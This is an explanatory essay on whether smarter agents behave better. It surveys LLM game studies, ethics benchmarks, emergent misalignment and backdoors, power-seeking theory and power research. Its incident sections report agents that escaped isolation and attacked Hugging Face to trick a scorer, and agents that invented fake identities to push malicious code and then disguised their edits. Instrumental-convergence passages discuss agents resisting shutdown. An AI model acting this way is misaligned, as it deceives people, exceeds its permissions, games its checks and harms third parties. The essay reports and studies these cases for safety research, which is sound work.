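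The story around a game can affect a model's choices as much as the payoffs do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Lorè and Heydari (2023) that presented games as dealings between diplomats or casual friends, among other settings. GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on the story, while those of Llama 2 and GPT-4 depended more on the structure of the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B kept cooperating and o1-mini kept defecting when the researchers changed the wording and some of the rules. Affonso planned to test different stories and goals but didn't do so on a large scale.

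Models also can't spend the points they win, whereas a student who defects in a laboratory game takes home more money. Unless the prompt sets a goal, a model has to infer what counts as doing well. GPT-5 Nano may defect because it treats the game as an exam question whose correct answer is the equilibrium. Its low score would then be weak evidence of selfishness. But an AI agent negotiating a contract also has to infer what its user wants, so a tendency to treat every situation as a contest could still do harm.

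Any result may also be out of date by the time it is published. De Melo and colleagues published their results for GPT-5.2 in October 2026, six months after Affonso reported on GPT-5.4. Payne describes a 2025 tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which OpenAI's models cooperated even when this put them at a serious disadvantage and Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. In Affonso's tests the following year, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated nine times as often as GPT-5 Mini.

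## Moral knowledge and conduct in language models

A model that defects in a game may still correctly predict that people would call the defection unfair. Researchers can test this moral knowledge separately by asking models moral questions, then check whether more capable models answer more accurately and behave better.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this with 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 general tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic, into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely that score tracked the models' results on tests of ethics:

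| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| **ETHICS** | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| **MACHIAVELLI** | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| **Sycophancy** | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

The more capable models understood ethics better, but they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. They also tended to do more harm in the adventure games, though the differences there were small.

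These models are now more than two years old. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same trend in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. The flattery may therefore not come only from companies training chat models to please users. A model that predicts human writing well may agree with the user because people often agree with each other.

### Newer tests of moral reasoning

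ETHICS tests whether a model recognises the right answer, while *MoReBench* (2025) also tests how the model reaches it. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), MoReBench has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria that experts wrote for judging a model's reasoning. Models' MoReBench scores correlated only weakly with their scores on other tests (−0.12 to 0.43). Their final answers averaged 85% on avoiding harm but only 65% on reasoning logically.

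The weak correlations may be partly explained by the choice of models. All were advanced reasoning models, and a link with ability is harder to see among models that are all capable, just as height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals than among people in general.

Such tests may also underestimate models' moral knowledge. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that models have substantial moral knowledge, and that even some smaller ones reason well about ethics when researchers question them better. It also cites a 2025 finding that people can rate a model's moral expertise about as highly as an expert ethicist's.

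Models seem to learn about morality from human writing long before developers train them to behave well. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes an earlier study in the same series, in which a simple classifier could tell moral from neutral text using only the internal activity of a model called OLMo-2. The classifier's accuracy levelled off early in pre-training, the stage when a model learns to predict text. But telling moral subjects from neutral ones is much easier than knowing what is right.

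More intelligent language models tend to have better moral understanding, at least until most models are good enough to know the ordinary answers to moral questions.

Language models' choices don't always match their moral explanations. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the two using stages of moral reasoning like Kohlberg's. Some models gave higher-stage explanations for choices typical of lower stages. The paper suggests that training teaches models to sound morally mature without the development that normally produces mature reasoning. The students who scored higher on the Defining Issues Test by answering as radicals also gave principled answers that didn't reflect their own priorities, but they did so deliberately.

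### Are larger models easier to correct?

Even if larger models don't behave better by themselves, developers might find them easier to train. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the work needed to keep a given problem under control as

*B* = *aN*<sup>*α*</sup>,

where *N* is the size of the model and *a* and *α* are constants for each problem. If a developer's budget for corrections grows in proportion to the model's size, the problem gets easier to manage when *α* is below 1 and harder when it is above 1.

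Canale tested this on models from the Qwen2.5 family, the largest 144 times the size of the smallest. The exponent was −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for stated dispositions (how a model says it is inclined to behave). At those rates, a model ten times larger needs slightly less work to keep it truthful and about three times as much to correct its stated dispositions. The work therefore grows more slowly than the model, but the exponents rose towards 1 among the largest models, so this advantage may not last.

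For sycophancy, the exponent was 0.89, which implies that a model ten times larger needs almost eight times as much work, but the result was too uncertain to show whether size helps. Canale also planted a bad behaviour that only a particular trigger would set off. Training removed it quickly when the trigger was known, but at four of the five model sizes it survived safety training that didn't target the trigger.

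*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) claims that truthfulness conflicts with reasoning ability in small models but improves along with it above a critical size. However, a model can give more true answers just by knowing more. Ren and colleagues found that scores on a popular truthfulness test correlated at 0.81 with general capability, so better scores on such tests don't necessarily mean a model is more honest.

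### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model, training it further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes said that it wanted to hurt people or take over the world.

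How often it did this depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was about 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked to show the effect, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

The effect didn't appear when the training code was secure. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it also didn't appear when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. So the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its flaws. To respond to that difference, the model must have had some grasp of how a helpful teacher differs from someone who hands over dangerous code without a warning. This moral knowledge may have helped the bad behaviour spread.

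Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Models trained on the bad advice became broadly misaligned, while models trained on good advice about the same subjects did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and printing counterfeit money.

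The researchers then examined GPT-4o's internal activity and found a pattern that they associated with a toxic character. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the retrained models made them behave better. After the training on insecure code, further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

A few hundred examples are much more likely to have changed how the model used its knowledge of ethics than to have added much to it. Its understanding probably stayed about the same while its conduct got much worse and then better again.

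However, attributing the effect to a toxic character may make it sound more orderly than it is. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models trained on odd but harmless preferences. A model trained on unusual aesthetic tastes gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and one trained on a taste for toilet humour did so 4.5% of the time. An earlier study found a rate of 4.0% after training on malicious code. Some of the apparent malice may therefore arise whenever training pushes a model far from its usual behaviour.

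### Larger models and bad lessons

Schreiber and Goldstein allowed for this by training two versions of each model, one on secure code and one on insecure code, and comparing them. They tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how the speaker would react to a betrayal. One model's secure-code version completed that sentence with the speaker ending the friendship, while its insecure-code version had the speaker threaten the person with a gun.

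Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned both times the researchers ran the experiment, and they were among the largest. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and the severity of misalignment was 0.67 for training on insecure code and 0.90 in a second experiment with reckless medical advice.

This result counts against the idea that more capable models will resist bad lessons. Larger models may be better at finding the general idea behind their training examples, which would also help them learn from good ones. But the study covers only 13 models, and size is an imperfect measure of ability. The few models above 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) also account for most of the correlation with insecure code.

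Developers can often prevent the effect by stopping training early. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in general, so stopping early worked in five of the seven cases while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. It didn't work for reckless medical advice, because what the models were taught was too close to the harm that the test measured.

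### Wrong goals or incoherence

A capable model could do harm by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, like the paperclip maximiser, or by acting erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by asking a model the same question many times. If it always makes the same mistake, they call the error "bias". If its answers vary, they call it "variance". Then

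error = bias² + variance,

and a model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

Researchers tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones.

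A more incoherent model can be less erratic overall, because incoherence here is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, half of it from variance, and a large one has an error of 10, with 70% from variance. The large model is more incoherent by this measure, but it has less variance (7 versus 20) and even less bias (3 versus 20).

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a hostile plan. That is somewhat reassuring about the paperclip maximiser, but it offers almost no reassurance about ethics, because an agent that acts erratically can still do serious harm. The researchers mostly used tasks with a clear right answer, and they believe training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, a highly capable model will pursue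 it consistently.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents (models that can use a computer and work through long tasks by themselves) a set of hacking exercises. Some were impossible by mistake, and many agents that received one of these looked for a way to cheat. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

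OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, The Decoder reported. METR's investigators read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards one goal that OpenAI had given them, which was to pass a test, so their failure doesn't look like incoherence.

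The agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. That isn't quite the same as judging the attack wrong, but they had enough information to know they should stop. At least one agent did refuse to take part, after reasoning that another agent's files were malicious.

The models cooperated very well. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group, which would count as generosity in a public goods game but made the attack worse for Hugging Face.

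The agents' strategic judgement was poor in one important respect. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the exercises, but they thought the scorer would check their method. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they tried to hide their cheating from the scorer. He and his two colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' work, too many to read closely, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behaviour.

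### Fake identities

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found deliberate deception by AI agents, described in its *Incident Report* on 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

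Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI had given them open internet access, turned off some of the developers' safeguards, and not told them to leave real people alone. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI is also unsure whether the agents always understood that the people were real.

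Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two:

| | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 43 | 9 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 35 | 1 |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 |

The runs behind the 21% figure for Mythos 5 weren't independent, so the figure shouldn't be read as the model's rate of such behaviour. One agent took most of the actions, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions it had left behind. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

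The Hugging Face attack doesn't provide a rate either. The 700 attackers were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but most of the others never joined the message board, so they didn't face the same choice. The agents that did join could see hundreds of others already taking part.

### The case for well-behaved models

Most of AISI's runs went as intended, and developers have some evidence that their training works. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for giving bad answers, the normal, safety-trained version became much less misaligned than a version without safety training. Safety training made no such difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of bad advice. They also showed that good training can quickly reverse the effects of bad training, using 200 harmless examples.

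Developers' own assessments are also fairly reassuring. Anthropic called Claude Opus 4.5 the best-aligned model it had released in the model's 2025 system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests. In a separate report that year, the company rated the risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible.

Anthropic was judging its own products, and both models are older than the ones in AISI's tests. But a low risk of catastrophe is compatible with frequent smaller incidents. If one run in 100,000 goes badly wrong and a company's models complete a million runs a day, there will be ten incidents a day. The risk of catastrophe also depends on what a model can do, so it can rise as models improve even if their inclinations stay the same.

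A developer's experience in training models doesn't guarantee that its models will behave well either. Greenblatt reports that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal OpenAI model, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. Such tests can reveal bad behaviour, but this one also gave the agents a chance to attack another company.

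### Why more incidents need not mean worse motives

These cases are strong evidence that a capable system can know a good deal about ethics and still act badly, but much weaker evidence that greater intelligence makes systems behave worse, even though The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

A weak model may be just as likely to try to break into another company's systems but fail at the first step, so the attempt goes unreported. Suppose two models each attempt a break-in in 1% of runs, and the weaker one succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred while the stronger one succeeds in half. The stronger model will cause 50 times as many break-ins, although both try equally often. Developers also give their most capable models harder tasks, more freedom and more time, which create more opportunities for trouble.

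For people living with these systems, the number of break-ins matters more than the reason for it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. But to learn whether intelligence itself affects a model's inclinations, researchers would have to give weak and strong models with similar training the same opportunities, and count attempts as well as successes. Commercial models rarely have such similar training.

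## Predicting the behaviour of powerful agents

People who have to prepare for a powerful agent can rarely run that kind of experiment. They want to know how the agent will treat them, but may know only that it is very capable.

Capability supports some predictions. An intelligent agent will usually have more accurate beliefs about whatever affects its goals, and will make fewer mistakes in carrying out a plan, as the high scorers at Warwick did. If its plan seems to have an obvious flaw, the agent has probably noticed it too. But it won't necessarily want to know more than it needs. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

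### Subgoals that suit almost any goal

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. Like the Go-playing machine that Müller and Cannon imagined, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off. It would also try to get more computing power so that it could play better.

Bostrom calls the general idea "instrumental convergence". Agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, because these are useful for almost anything. He lists five:

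- staying in existence;
- keeping their present final goals;
- becoming more intelligent;
- improving their technology;
- acquiring resources.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved somewhat like this. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of METR's report, said in an interview that the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group, without a specific plan for how it would help them cheat.

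An agent doesn't always have reason to pursue these subgoals. One with reliable advisers may not need to become more intelligent, and one whose rivals have already claimed everything nearby may have no resources to collect. The reasons to pursue them are strongest for an agent that has no equals and can expand easily. Bostrom imagines such an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might still acquire more resources to keep rechecking the count, if it had no better use for them.

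An agent may not pursue everything it would find useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Fewer still would want to rule the world. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe therefore has to show that the agent would care so little about humans that it would permanently disempower them. This is a good objection to predicting disaster from intelligence alone, but it is less reassuring about an unfamiliar agent, which may have none of the other values that stop people from robbing banks.

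Some researchers have tried to prove that most agents would seek power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built an early mathematical model because they thought the existing arguments were mainly philosophical. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved theorems about agents that can keep their options open. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on nine times out of ten.

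*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that this depends on how we count the outcomes. If the designers replaced the shutdown state with a thousand harmless ones, in each of which the agent counts a different flock of sheep forever, the same reasoning would imply that almost every agent would choose to count sheep. A sensible agent might treat all thousand as much the same, but then the number of outcomes was a poor guide to its behaviour even before the shutdown state was replaced.

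*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the idea of convergence, but shows that we often can't say which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options:

- It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
- It can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others.

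Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, and an agent can either rule one out or raise the chance of one to a half. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will rule it out. If the agent likes only one, it will raise that outcome's chance to a half, because ruling out another would raise it only to a third. To predict the choice, we have to know something about what the agent wants.

The exception is an agent that could gain almost total control. Whatever the agent wants, being able to bring about nearly any outcome is at least as good for it as any other position. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts behaviour better when one agent can overpower everyone else than when many rivals can resist it.

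### Will it maximise expected utility?

Many of these arguments treat the agent as maximising expected utility. For each option, such an agent multiplies the value it places on each possible result (its utility) by that result's probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

Some writers argue that advanced AI would have to behave like this, or others could exploit it. Suppose a woman prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. If she will pay a penny for each swap, a trader can take her from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple, and she will have spent three pennies to end up with what she started with. A clever agent should avoid such traps. Mathematicians have also proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions, one of which rules out cycles like this, acts as if it were maximising expected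 utility.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) disputes each part of this argument. One of the four conditions is continuity, which implies that an agent will accept a small enough risk of something bad for the chance of something better. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid even the tiniest risk of a particular disaster. That may be unwise, but nobody has shown how to turn it into a guaranteed loss.

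He also doubts that avoiding all such losses would be worth the effort. Inconsistent preferences do no harm unless somebody finds and exploits them, and consistent preferences don't protect an agent from fraud or threats. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can make their preferences circular, yet their companies survive in competitive markets. More intelligence might make consistency harder, because an agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

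His most important objection is that *any* behaviour maximises expected utility for some set of values. The woman with the fruit may have wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. So even if we knew that an AI would maximise expected utility, we could not predict anything it would do without knowing something about its values.

Bales accepts that pressure to perform well may make AI systems more consistent, especially where others are likely to exploit them. His argument also doesn't show that an inconsistent agent is safe, since a democracy can win a war even though its policies may change with every election.

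### Where goals and restraint come from

To predict an agent's goals, we need to know how it came to have them. Bostrom thinks we would have some idea of an alien's motives because it would have evolved. It would probably care about food, injury and its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind needn't care about any of this. If its designers are competent, the best guide to its goals may be what they intended. A mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, though the copying or later changes could corrupt them.

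The Oliners' study of rescuers suggests that upbringing affects how people behave. Training affects how language models behave, since models from different developers cooperate at very different rates even when their strategic skills are similar. Selection can also change which goals are common among the agents we meet, for instance if the most expansionist settlers reach us first.

Incentives and institutions can restrain an agent whose goals are bad. But a potential victim who can't punish the agent has to rely on the agent's goals, on protection by others, or on being worth more to the agent unharmed. Bostrom warns that if a superintelligence cooperates only because cooperating serves some other goal, it will stop as soon as harming humans serves that goal better.

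### What a correlation implies

If intelligence and moral conduct are jointly normal in some population, with correlation *r*, then agents *z* standard deviations above average in intelligence will be, on average, *rz* standard deviations above average in conduct. Their conduct will vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), measured in the same units.

These are the results for an agent three standard deviations above average in intelligence:

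| Correlation | Expected conduct, in standard deviations above average | Chance of below-average conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 50% |
| **0.2** | 0.6 | 27% |
| **0.5** | 1.5 | 4% |

At a correlation of 0.2, more than a quarter of these exceptionally intelligent agents would behave worse than average. At 0.5, intelligence would be much better evidence of good conduct, but one agent in 25 would still behave worse than average.

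The calculation assumes that the same straight-line relationship and the same spread hold at every level of intelligence. That assumption is least safe at the extremes, where there is very little data to check it. Only about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average, so a study of 1,000 people would include one or two. The predicted chance of below-average conduct keeps falling as intelligence rises. With a correlation of 0.2, it is only 2% at ten standard deviations above average, but no such person has ever lived.

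A small group of exceptions can also make the formula badly wrong. Suppose 2% of agents have no conscience, however intelligent they are, and their conduct is three standard deviations below the average for everyone else. If the correlation among the other 98% is 0.2, the correlation for the whole population would still be about 0.18, so a forecaster who had only that figure might not suspect anything. Assuming bell curves, they would think that fewer than one in 2,000 highly intelligent agents behaved that badly, when the real figure would be one in 50.

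### Does the human link carry over?

More intelligent people are less likely to be convicted of violent crime and, in Sweden, more likely to give to charity. Some people think we should expect any link between intelligence and good conduct in humans to hold for AI or aliens too, unless somebody can explain why it would disappear. They ask why intelligence and goals don't seem to vary independently in humans if they can in machines.

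Sceptics reply that the link between intelligence and ethics in humans depends on a psychology that other minds may not share. They compare extrapolating from humans to those minds with trusting an enormous untested rocket because big rockets explode less often than small ones. Supporters answer that big rockets are safer because engineers test them more carefully, since losing one costs more. They argue that nobody tests intelligent people more carefully, so the link in humans must have another cause.

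That is a fair point, but the extrapolation depends on what the cause is:

- If intelligent people avoid crime because they foresee prison, the link could extend to an AI that people can punish, but not to one they can't.
- If they avoid it because they can earn a good living legally, the link may not extend to an agent that can take what it wants more cheaply than it can trade for it.
- If intelligence helps them act on the sympathy they already feel, the link could extend to an alien species with similar sympathy, but not to a mind that has none.

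Language models are difficult to predict because they could learn either concern for others or selfishness from human writing, and developers then change the models' behaviour further.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about unfamiliar minds. The most plausible explanations of the human link all depend on things that a machine or an alien may lack. This is enough to doubt that the link would stay the same in a machine, even without proof that it would disappear.

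### Does power change conduct?

Having power may also change how an agent behaves. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to remember having power over someone and others to remember someone having power over them. Everyone then drew a letter E on their forehead. People who had remembered having power more often drew it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, which suggested that power made them worse at taking another person's point of view.

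Attempts to repeat this have been disappointing. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, which failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, found an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean no effect. They therefore couldn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* describes a failed replication of another study, on empathic concern. The powerful and powerless groups, 265 people in all, did not differ significantly.

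Research on power and helping others is also inconclusive. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on helping. The effect varied with whether others could see the behaviour and with the kind of appeal for help. *When those who know do share* reports five experiments with 1,305 people, in which power didn't make people less willing to share information.

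These studies may not have made participants feel very powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three studies that used common methods of making people feel powerful, such as asking them to remember having power. In two of the studies, the methods did not change participants' sense of power. Even when the methods work, remembering a week in charge of a team is very different from running a country without courts or a free press, so the experiments are weak evidence that great power is harmless.

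Power may also make people act more like themselves. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies, led by Tyler Sabey, which found that power amplifies leaders' existing traits and affects behaviour more through emotion than through thought. Marius van Dijke holds a similar view, which he says could explain why power makes some people more selfish and others more generous (Rotterdam School of Management, 2018). If power does amplify existing traits, an agent's goals matter more as it gains power.

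How the agent gained power matters too. *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. Dominant people may also be more likely to seek power, so dishonesty could be common among the powerful even if power doesn't make people dishonest.

The balance of power may affect honesty. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* describes an experiment in which participants were more honest when power was more evenly balanced, possibly because they feared punishment from the people they were dealing with.

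### A forecasting procedure

A forecaster can put these considerations together in four steps:

1. Work out what the agent can do, and assume it will pursue its goals competently.
2. Find out what produced its goals. List several goals it might have as a result, with a rough probability for each.
3. For each goal, ask whether the agent would benefit from harming the weaker party, allowing for anyone who could punish it.
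4. Combine the answers, then look for evidence that would distinguish the possible goals.

Suppose a fleet of intelligent machines arrives in a planetary system whose only inhabitants have radio but no spacecraft. The fleet has crossed interstellar space, so it can presumably mine, build and plan far better than the inhabitants can. It will want metal and energy for almost any goal. The inhabitants can't hurt it, and it needs nothing from them.

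They know little about its builders. An evolved social species might have given its machines some concern for others, but that concern might not include strangers, and the machines might not have kept it. The inhabitants also know that fleets which stop to protect every inhabited planet may spread more slowly than those that don't. They settle on the following guesses:

| The fleet's attitude to them | Probability | Chance of serious harm in the first century |
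|---|---|---|
| **Caring** | 30% | 2% |
| **Indifferent** | 60% | 20% |
| **Hostile** | 10% | 90% |

An indifferent fleet probably wouldn't harm the inhabitants at first, because asteroids are easier to mine than a planet with strong gravity. The overall chance of serious harm in the first century is (0.3 × 0.02) + (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.9), or about 22%. If the inhabitants learned that the fleet was even more intelligent than they had thought, they would have no obvious reason to change the 30%.

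Suppose a century passes peacefully. This almost rules out a hostile fleet, but the probability that the fleet cares about them rises only to about 38%, because an indifferent fleet would probably have left them alone too. Meanwhile, the fleet has used up the asteroids. If an indifferent fleet now has an 80% chance of harming them in the next century, and the other chances stay the same, the overall risk is about 51%, higher than when the fleet arrived.

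They would learn more from how the fleet behaved when restraint meant going without something it needed. Suppose they discover that it once needed metal badly but left the planet of another helpless species alone. They think a caring fleet would have done this 95% of the time, an indifferent one 20% and a hostile one 5%. The probability that the fleet cares about them would then rise to about 74%, and the risk over the next century would fall to about 22%.
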